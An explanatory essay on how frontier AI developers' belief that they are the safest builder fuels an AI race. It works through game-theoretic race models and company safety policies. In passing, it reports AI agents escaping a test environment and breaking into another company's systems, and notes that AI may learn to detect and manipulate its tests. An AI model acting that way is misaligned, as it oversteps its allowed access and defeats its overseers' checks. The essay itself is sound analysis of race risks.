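# Overconfidence in One's Own Ability to Build Beneficial AI, and Its Effect on the AI Race

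## What the belief is, and when it counts as overconfidence

A company or government that builds advanced artificial intelligence may believe that the technology is more likely to turn out well in its own hands than in a rival's. Several seem to believe this at once, although at most one can be the most likely to succeed. The belief can become a reason to build the technology first, even for people who think it could be catastrophic. Whether an actor holds the belief, whether the belief is mistaken, and whether it changes what the actor does are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

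In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and that the company has since presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. Coxon wrote that his colleagues understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written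 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Both companies kept building, although OpenAI had paused parts of its work after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. In the week of Pachocki's warning, OpenAI disclosed a model stronger than the one it had just released.

One departing employee's account of his colleagues' motives is thin evidence, but the companies' own policies contain related reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company promises to delay development when it is clearly ahead or has strong evidence that its competitors have contained the risk, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other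 cases too. OpenAI writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations did much the same. No company claims in these passages to be the best developer, and the reasoning depends only on the weaker premise that some rival would be careless.

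### Frontier developers, alignment and the race

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google as the top American labs, and Chinese companies compete with them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the AI evaluation organisation METR counted twelve developers that had published policies for severe risks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Publishing such a policy does not by itself make a company a frontier developer.

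Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a system on data and feedback rather than writing out its goals, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to pursue. That inference gets harder as systems improve, and Anthropic expects that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate its tests. Alignment alone does not make AI beneficial, because even a perfectly aligned system would carry out a bad plan if its user had one. The system also has to stay under human control, and people have to use it in ways that leave people in general better off.

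A race here means a competition to reach advanced AI first in which going faster means giving up some safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that advanced AI is quicker and easier to build if the builder ignores safety. Testing takes time, and safety research uses staff and money that could go into making the system more capable. The paper adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warned early on of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

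*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied the trade-off between speed and safety in a laboratory game. Pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices earned more immediately and moved the player forward faster, but they raised that player's own risk of a setback if the player won or tied. In the real race, a catastrophe would also harm people who never entered it. Going slower does not always improve safety, however. Anthropic argues that a responsible developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research, presumably because other developers then have the systems that most need study.

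### Three kinds of overconfidence

Confidence is a mistake only when it exceeds what the facts or evidence support. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors, and illustrated them with a ten-question quiz.

- Overestimation is thinking your own performance or chance of success better than it is. A student believes she got five answers right and got three.
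- Overplacement is thinking yourself better, compared with others, than you are. A student believes her score was the best in the class, and half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being surer of a judgement than the evidence allows. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and for many ranges like it, fewer than half of the ranges contain the right answer.

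A frontier developer shows overestimation if it puts its chance of building beneficial AI at 80% when the evidence supports 30%. It shows overplacement if it exaggerates its advantage over a rival, and overprecision if it insists its chance lies between 75% and 85% when nobody could narrow it down that far.

These errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen quizzes each, some easy and some very hard, and asked them to estimate their own scores and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 right answers out of ten but estimated 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 but estimated 8.64. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate themselves on hard tasks while believing that they did worse than others, and underestimate themselves on easy tasks while believing that they did better.

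Vanity is not needed to explain this. Suppose a student expects an average score of 5, takes the quiz and learns that she scored 9. She knows her own result and nobody else's. Part of the surprise probably means that the quiz was easy, and part that she did unusually well. In Moore and Healy's model her best guess at the average is

α × 5 + (1 − α) × 9, where α = v(L) / (v(S) + v(L)).

Here v(L) is how much scores vary between people on the same quiz, and v(S) is how much the average varies from quiz to quiz. If the two are equal, α is one half and she guesses that others averaged 7. If the quiz was easy and everyone scored 9, she has placed herself two points too high, even though her reasoning was sensible. If everyone had scored 1, the same reasoning would have led her to guess that others averaged 3 and place herself two points too low.

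This makes it risky to infer from "people are overconfident" that AI companies overrate themselves relative to their rivals. Aligning a superintelligent system looks very hard, and on hard tasks people usually rank themselves too low relative to others. But the developers have not yet attempted that task. Each has seen its own safety work on today's systems in far more detail than anyone else's. If that work went better than expected, each developer, reasoning like the student, would rank itself above its rivals.

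### Four beliefs inside "we would do it better"

Nate Soares, a critic of the companies who posts as So8res (2026), describes their position in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*: they cannot stop the train, but they can "race more safely than the competition". A sentence of that kind can rest on any of four beliefs:

- we can get there first;
- we are better at making AI safe;
- we would use it better;
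- our rivals would do it badly.

Somebody can hold one of these without the rest. A government might think its scientists are no more careful than a rival's and still fear what the rival would do with the resulting AI. Axios reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". He was expressing a fear of losing and made no claim about American skill at alignment. The view that Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff is also mainly a low opinion of everyone else.

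The middle two beliefs can be written as a product. If a developer wins the race, the chance of a good outcome is the chance that its AI is safe multiplied by the chance that it uses a safe AI well. A developer might give itself 60% on each, which makes 36%. It might give its rival 60% for safety and 20% for good use, or the reverse, which makes 12% either way. The perceived gap, meaning how much likelier the developer thinks its own AI is to turn out well, is 24 percentage points in both cases. But proof that the rival's safety work is excellent would do little to reassure a developer worried about the rival's intentions.

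The four beliefs also differ in how far evidence can settle them. Model releases and test scores give some idea of who is ahead, though a lab may be holding back a stronger model, and eventually it may be clear to everyone who arrived first. Skill at safety is harder to judge. Outsiders can compare incident records and published safeguards, but if Pachocki is right that no lab has solved the problem, they are comparing partial solutions. Anthropic concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". On good use, two governments could agree on every fact about each other's plans and still disagree about which plan is good, in which case neither is overconfident in the psychologists' sense. A judgement that rivals would do badly depends on information that the rivals have reasons to keep secret.

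### When the claims cannot all be true

Suppose five developers each give themselves a 50% chance of being the one most likely to build beneficial AI. Those chances add up to 250%. Leaving ties aside, exactly one developer can be the most likely, so the chances should add up to 100%, or an average of 20% each. The group is overconfident by an average of 30 percentage points.

The sum does not show which member is wrong. An outsider who had seen everybody's internal evidence might give developer A 90% and the other four 10% between them. A's estimate of 50% would then be 40 points too low. The other four claim 200% together, which would be 190 points too high, leaving the same net excess of 150 points. If A lowered its estimate because it heard that it belonged to an overconfident group, the estimate would become less accurate. But the other four may feel as sure of their evidence as A does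 of its own.

This arithmetic applies only to claims that exclude one another, and many of developers' claims about themselves do not. For example, Moore and Healy point out that a majority can be better than average when the scores are skewed, though a majority cannot be above the median. If four developers each had a 40% chance of success and the fifth had 10%, the average would be 34%, and four of the five could truthfully call themselves better than average. Those four could also truthfully say that they are safer than the most careless competitor, which is nearly all that Anthropic's argument about the weakest protections requires. If all five would build AI badly, each could even be right that its rivals would do so, and its mistake would be to think itself an exception.

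Two developers' claims can also seem to conflict when they don't, because the developers mean different things by success. One may mean that a system never escapes control, and the other that no single government gains too much power.

Moore and Healy could mark eighteen quizzes for every student, but advanced AI may well arrive only once. If a developer gave itself an 80% chance of success and failed, that single result would not show whether it had been overconfident or unlucky. Any charge of overconfidence against a particular developer must therefore be based on the evidence it had when it formed its estimate.

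### Ranking and absolute chance

A developer may be right to think itself the best and still be badly wrong about its chance of success. Mowshowitz (2026), writing about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best one available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

Moore and Healy's measure of overplacement takes the advantage a person believes she has and subtracts the advantage she really has. Applied to the chance of building beneficial AI, with invented figures, it gives these results:

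| The developer | Own chance: believed / real | Rival's chance: believed / real | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overrates both equally | 80% / 30% | 60% / 10% | 50 points | 0 |
| knows itself, underrates the rival | 30% / 30% | 5% / 25% | 0 | 20 points |
| overrates itself more than the rival | 80% / 30% | 40% / 10% | 50 points | 20 points |
| has the order backwards | 60% / 30% | 40% / 50% | 30 points | 40 points |

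Only the developer in the bottom row is wrong about who is better. The developer that overrates both equally is right that it is safer than its rival, and right that its advantage is 20 points, but it believes it will probably succeed when it will probably fail. The developer that rates itself accurately exaggerates its advantage only because it underrates its rival, so more modesty about its own abilities would not correct the error.

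## How thinking oneself the safest builder becomes a reason to race

Two developers who want the same outcome can still race each other if each believes it is more likely than the other to achieve it. The example below is hypothetical, with numbers chosen for simple arithmetic rather than as estimates of any real developer's chances.

### Two developers with one goal

Developers A and B are both trying to build advanced AI. Each wants only that the first advanced AI turns out well, whoever builds it, and neither cares about profit, power or credit. But A thinks its own AI would turn out well with probability 0.8 and B's with 0.5, and B thinks the reverse.

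Each of two developers can work cautiously or race. Racing means skipping some tests, which lowers the racer's own chance of a good outcome by 0.06. If both make the same choice, each has a 1/2 chance of finishing first. If only one races, it has a 3/4 chance.

If both are cautious, A expects a good outcome with probability 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.65. If A races alone, the figure is 3/4 × 0.74 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Racing makes A's AI more dangerous, but it also makes B's AI less likely to arrive first, and A thinks the exchange worth making. These are all four cases as A sees them:

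| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| **A races** | 0.68 | 0.59 |

A does better by racing no matter what B does, so racing is A's dominant strategy. B's table is the same with the names swapped, so both race. Each ends up with an outcome it rates at 0.59, although each rates mutual caution at 0.65.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated, although nobody here is selfish, unlike the prisoners in the usual story. Zollman (2019), in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist*, found the same structure in an ordinary disagreement. Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that a novelist will finish a series, and Bob thinks 75%. Each wants both of them to have accurate beliefs. Both would rather meet in the middle than stay where they are, because each expects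 the other's gain in accuracy to exceed their own loss. But each would most like the other to move alone. Zollman points out that his examples depend on dropping the common prior, game theorists' usual assumption that people's beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence.

### How large the disagreement has to be

Write p for the chance A gives its own AI, q for the chance it gives B's, and c for the safety cost of racing. The perceived gap is g = p − q. If B is cautious, A's gain from racing is

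[3/4 (p − c) + 1/4 q] − [1/2 p + 1/2 q] = (g − 3c) / 4.

If B races, A's gain from racing too is

[1/2 (p − c) + 1/2 (q − c)] − [1/4 p + 3/4 (q − c)] = (g − c) / 4.

Whether or not B races, racing raises A's chance of being first by 25 percentage points and lowers B's by the same amount, which A values at g/4. If B is cautious, racing makes the AI less safe in the three quarters of cases where A wins. If B races, the loss of safety is smaller, because some of the AI that A displaces would have been rushed too.

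The two formulas divide the possibilities into three ranges:

- If the gap is more than 3c, A races whatever B does.
- If the gap is between c and 3c, A prefers to do whatever B does.
- If the gap is less than c, A stays cautious whatever B does.

With a safety cost of 6 percentage points, the boundaries are 18 and 6 points, and the 30-point gap in the example is well above both. Suppose instead that each developer gives itself 0.8 and its rival 0.68, a gap of 12 points. If the rival is cautious, caution is worth 0.74 to a developer and racing 0.725. If the rival races, caution is worth 0.665 and racing 0.68. Mutual caution and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

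*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar pattern in nuclear strategy. If the other side holds back, each side gets 0 by holding back too and −2 by striking first and suffering retaliation, so it holds back. If the other side is going to strike, it gets −4 by striking as well and −5 by waiting, so it strikes. Reassurance about the other side's plans can therefore be enough to keep the peace. It would not be enough with the 30-point gap, because A would race even against a rival it knew to be cautious.

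The ranges also depend on how much safety a developer loses by hurrying. With the gap fixed at 30 points, racing is dominant if it lowers safety by less than 10 points, and caution is dominant if racing lowers safety by more than 30. Katja Grace made the size of this loss a central question in a 2023 essay for Time. She argued that in a classic arms race one party could always, in theory, get ahead and win, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. Her later post *AI as a Trojan horse race* adds that the fact that companies are racing does not show that going fast is good for them, "even selfishly".

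Racing may also raise the chance of being first by less than the example assumes. If racing alone raised it only from 50% to 60%, the boundaries would rise to 4c and 6c, or 24 and 36 points. The two developers, with the same 30-point disagreement, would then have a stable outcome in which both were cautious.

These formulas depend only on the gap between p and q, so in this example overplacement leads to mistaken racing, while overestimation alone does not. One developer in the earlier table overrates itself and its rival equally, so it still has the gap right, at 20 points. It races, and it would still race if it learned the true figures. Another developer rates itself correctly but underrates its rival, so it believes the gap is 25 points when it is actually 5. It races, although caution would have been the better choice in every case under the true figures.

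That holds only because somebody is certain to build the AI. If the developers could also agree to build nothing for now, it would matter a great deal whether the chance of success was 80% or 30%.

### When both agree who is better

Suppose A and B agree that A's AI would turn out well with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.5. The four outcomes have the same values as before, but now both developers assign the same value to each.

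| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| **A races** | 0.68 | 0.59 |

B has no reason to race, because racing would only make its own, worse AI more likely to arrive first and make that AI less safe. A has a reason to race, and B agrees, because both think 0.68 is the best result available. If B could drop out, A could take its time and the result would rise to 0.8.

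A developer that races because it thinks itself safer may be right, and may be safer by enough to justify the hurry. The belief leads to a race between A and B because each thinks itself the safer one. Both act the same way, so their behaviour does not show which of them is mistaken. If A is right and B races anyway, A's best reply is still to race, which gives 0.59 rather than 0.53.

When both developers race instead of being cautious, the chance of a good outcome also falls by 6 percentage points whoever is right, because racing makes both AIs less safe without changing either developer's odds of finishing first. If both developers really have a 50% chance of producing a good outcome when cautious, racing lowers it to 44%. If both really have an 80% chance, racing lowers it to 74%.

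*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so shared beliefs may be hard to reach.

### Adding money and the size of the disaster

The example leaves out the motives that most people would name first, such as profit. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a model in which profit can keep companies racing without any disagreement about who is safer. The example also fixes the odds of finishing first, gives each developer a single decision, and treats all good outcomes as equally good and all bad ones as equally bad.

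Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, relaxes some of this. In his model the first developer to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, takes the whole prize V if the system is safe. It pays a cost I to deploy. If the system is unsafe, everybody suffers a loss D, including the developer that came second. With p and q again for the chances that a developer gives itself and its rival, the advantage of deploying first over letting the rival do so is

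pV − I + D(p − q).

If the developer thinks both sides are equally safe, the last term is zero. The size of the disaster then does not affect the choice, because the developer would suffer equally no matter who caused it. If the developer thinks it is the safer side, the last term is positive, and Tan calls it the "saviour premium".

If p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and the deployment cost is 10, then without the premium the developer would want to go first only if the prize were worth more than 12.5. If the developer would lose 20 in a disaster, the premium is 6 and the threshold falls to 5. If it would lose 100, the premium is 30, three times the deployment cost, so it would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing to it.

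In this model, the worse a developer thinks a failure would be, the more it will give up to stop a less careful rival from deploying first. Tan concludes that the developers most worried about catastrophe, and about their rivals' weaker safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race. However, his formula compares deploying first only with the rival deploying first. If the rival would also hold back, waiting is worth more than the formula implies, and fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to wait.

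### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), starts from rivalry rather than disagreement. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

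The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 10, teams can differ by up to 10 points in capability, but a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point. When μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

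Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this close to the real situation in AI research, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

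s = μ / (en).

If μ, which measures how much capability matters, is at least en, the enmity between teams times the number of teams, then the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with enmity and the number of teams and falls as capability matters more. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when enmity is 1 and zero when enmity is one half.

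### Distrust as enmity

Enmity in this model is a preference and need not involve any belief about who is more competent. A government might simply hate the thought of its rival winning. But distrust of a rival has the same mathematical effect. The developer described earlier gives itself a 60% chance of using a safe AI well and its rival a 20% chance. It therefore values its rival's safe AI only a third as much as its own, and behaves like a team with an enmity of two thirds.

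Distrust of a rival's safety work is harder to fit into the model, which assumes that a rival's AI is exactly as safe as the precautions the rival takes. Armstrong and colleagues do not extend the model to cover such distrust, but the extension is simple. Suppose two teams each believe that, given equal precautions, the rival's AI would be only five eighths as likely to turn out well, which is the ratio of 0.5 to 0.8. Each then acts as if its enmity were three eighths. If μ is 0.5 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 / (3/8 × 2), or about 0.67. If each is right about itself and wrong about the other, they run a 33% risk of disaster, whereas two teams that knew they were equally good and had no other enmity would run no risk.

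The distinction still matters for what could stop the race. Evidence that a rival is competent could in principle remove distrust, but it would not change the mind of a government that objects to its rival winning, however competent that rival is.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give two sources of enmity between states. One is existing rivalry. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is how much the technology would change the balance of power. Losing a race to build a slightly better fighter jet does limited harm, even when the winner is a bitter enemy.

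At the extreme, a state may prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave this preference, an enmity above 1, out of their model, but people expressed it in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

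### More teams and more information

More knowledge about capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that know nothing about capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's. When teams know only their own, a highly capable team can be careful, while a weak one cuts corners. Each team's safety level is x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where x is its capability, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. A disaster is therefore likely only if every team is weak, since otherwise a strong and careful team wins.

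When capabilities are public, how careful the leader can be depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Overtaking is worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. The leader can therefore take full precautions if its margin is large, but hardly any if the second team is close behind, however capable the leader is.

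These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for some sample values:

| Teams | Weight of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the third row and better in the second, so their ranking depends on the other values.

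Additional teams usually increase the risk of disaster, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. With μ at 5 and enmity at one half, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a different kind of race and finds the opposite of the usual result. His players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, and merging two careful developers would not remove that player. Whether reducing the number of teams is good advice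 therefore depends on which model fits AI better.

The result on information also depends on how much a small lead matters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck, so a small lead in performance makes a state only somewhat more likely to win. Cutting corners then improves a state's chances less, which gives two evenly matched states less reason to do it. In their simulation with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The threshold is about where a lead of 0.1, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, gives a 65% chance of winning.

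The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by quickly building more missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness also intensified competition in the space race, where the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to prioritise a satellite programme he had neglected.

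Information about who is safer would work differently from information about who is ahead. If a developer learned that its rival's safety work was as good as its own, the perceived safety gap would shrink, and so would the part of enmity that comes from distrust. A developer in either model has no reason to hide good safety work from its rivals, unless showing it would also reveal how capable its systems are.

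### Races that unfold over time

In *Racing to the Precipice* the teams choose once, and the best score wins. Real developers can wait, learn more and decide again. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can do this with a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge rises through three levels, with some chance of moving up in every period, and at the third level the technology is safe. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the stronger version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of disaster.

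In this model, a state gets 0 if it wins and −e if its rival wins, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is always less than 1, so each state would rather lose than see a disaster. States still gamble, because waiting gives the rival time to win. Higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, whereas most other factors can raise or lower it.

Better safety is one of those other factors, because making the most powerful version less dangerous also makes states more willing to deploy it. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and the race starts with one state ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state has to deploy anything while one is ahead. If safety research brings the risk below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster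 rises. Further improvements then reduce it. At high enmity, states are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so safety research is more likely to help.

The case for racing in order to do safety research is complicated by the fact that a developer's discoveries may lead a rival to deploy something it otherwise wouldn't have. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it reduces the risk substantially.

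The model also shows when a race is most dangerous. The state that is behind waits if enmity is low or if its inferior technology gives it little chance of winning, and the risk then rises if it catches up. It gambles if enmity is high and its technology gives it a real chance. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because a state that knows more can get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the gambling state to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting across the track. They look at the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real states that fail to coordinate on it could do worse.

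*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a similar pattern in a laboratory game. Players tended to choose unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. These findings come from exploratory analyses, but they support the prediction about states that are behind. They do not test the effect of enmity, because players risked setbacks only to themselves.

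The leader may have to respond to a gamble of this kind. If it expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system, it may deploy its own early, partly to win and partly to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. The leader is then right to think the rival reckless, but the rival may be reckless only because it is behind and fears what the leader would do with a victory, rather than because it is incompetent or indifferent to safety. If the leader concludes that the rival is careless by nature, it will overlook how its own lead and the rival's distrust helped make the rival careless.

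## How much of the race would happen without overconfidence

Companies could race even if each judged its own and its rivals' safety work perfectly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that each company would slow down only if the others did. Both could give that answer without believing their own company was the safest.

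One way to find out how much of the race comes from competition is to study models in which every player judges the risks correctly, then see what changes when players misjudge them.

### A disaster that falls on everyone

The "saviour premium" disappears from Tan's model if the two players are equally safe and know it. In this basic version, the second player may also receive a share S of the prize V. With p as the chance that the system is safe, I as the cost of deploying first and D as each player's loss in a disaster, the expected payoffs are

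first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

second: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)p).

This example uses the earlier figures of 0.8 for p, 10 for I and 100 for D, and the winner keeps the whole prize. The threshold for going first is again 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 37.5. If the prize is 20, the first player expects to lose 14 and the second expects to lose 20, so both try to go first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 and moves the upper one to 262.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger without making anyone more careful.

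Someone who counted both players' losses would wait for a prize of 62.5 in the original example. Also counting the losses of people outside the race would justify waiting even longer.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player does not. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds back can avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan's second player cannot avoid the disaster even by holding back. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race has begun and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Players with accurate judgment therefore race in Tan's model but can hold back in the RAND model, because there they still think they can influence what the rival does.

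Tan also expects a limited disaster, sometimes called a warning shot, to do little by itself. It might convince both players that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the choice between going first and second. If each player also thinks it is the safer one, a larger D increases the saviour premium, and the warning speeds up the race.

### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a windfall clause, a commitment by the winner to share its gains. In the example, giving the second player 40% of the prize raises the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment benefits the two players jointly. The general formula is

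S = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D).

With an equal split, no prize is large enough to make going first worthwhile.

The other is a liability that only the first player pays. If that player owes an extra 2D after a failure, it weighs the rival's losses as well as its own, and the threshold is again 62.5. Tan concedes that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive, and that a smaller sum would still make deployment somewhat less attractive.

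These remedies work for players who agree that they are equally safe. Tan does not calculate how well they work for players who each think themselves safer, but his payoffs can be extended to that case. If a player gives itself a chance p and its rival a chance q, its advantage from going first is

V[(1 − S)p − Sq] − I + D(p − q).

If each player puts its own chance of building beneficial AI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.5, and the second player receives 40% of the prize, the advantage of racing is 0.28V + 20, which is positive for any prize. With an equal split it is 0.15V + 20. Sharing the prize removes accurate players' reason for racing, but these overconfident players also want to prevent each other from causing a disaster, and would race for that reason even if there were no prize.

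Liability also loses much of its deterrent effect, because a player that overrates its own safety does not expect to pay. Suppose each player's real chance of success is 0.5. Under the 2D rule, players with accurate estimates would wait for a prize of 220. A player that puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.5 would deploy for any prize above 25. Tan's practical version is better protected against this mistake, because the penalty would depend on an outside judgement instead of the developer's own estimate. The developer would deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

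### When accurate rivals stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies earn more as they advance a technology, but each step carries some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company that stops cannot restart, and the risk ends only if both stop.

Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3% if its rival stopped, but by only 1% if the rival continued too. The month also carries a 2% risk of disaster. If both companies continue, each accepts a 2% risk for a 1% gain, which isn't worth it. Each may still continue, because if the other stopped, continuing would raise its profits by 3%.

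Fudenberg and Koh prove that companies which see each other's decisions immediately will not go past the point where the risk equals the gain from advancing alone, here 3% a month. At that point, a company that stops knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to go on. The limit is the same for a single company that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop. Companies with accurate beliefs can therefore take as much risk as a persistently overoptimistic one, and an observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell whether their beliefs were accurate.

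This limit disappears if companies are slow enough to learn what their rivals are doing. Racing until disaster then becomes an equilibrium, because a company that stops cannot expect its rival to notice in time.

Whether companies race also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where both companies would like to stop at once if the other did, but each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is intermediate, they may stop immediately or never. If it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. A company that unfairly distrusts its rival could therefore keep both racing when they would otherwise have stopped, even if it did not overestimate its own abilities.

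### Capability, safety and hazard

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can slow down and speed up again. Each chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed speed k between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time and may grow with the company's distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

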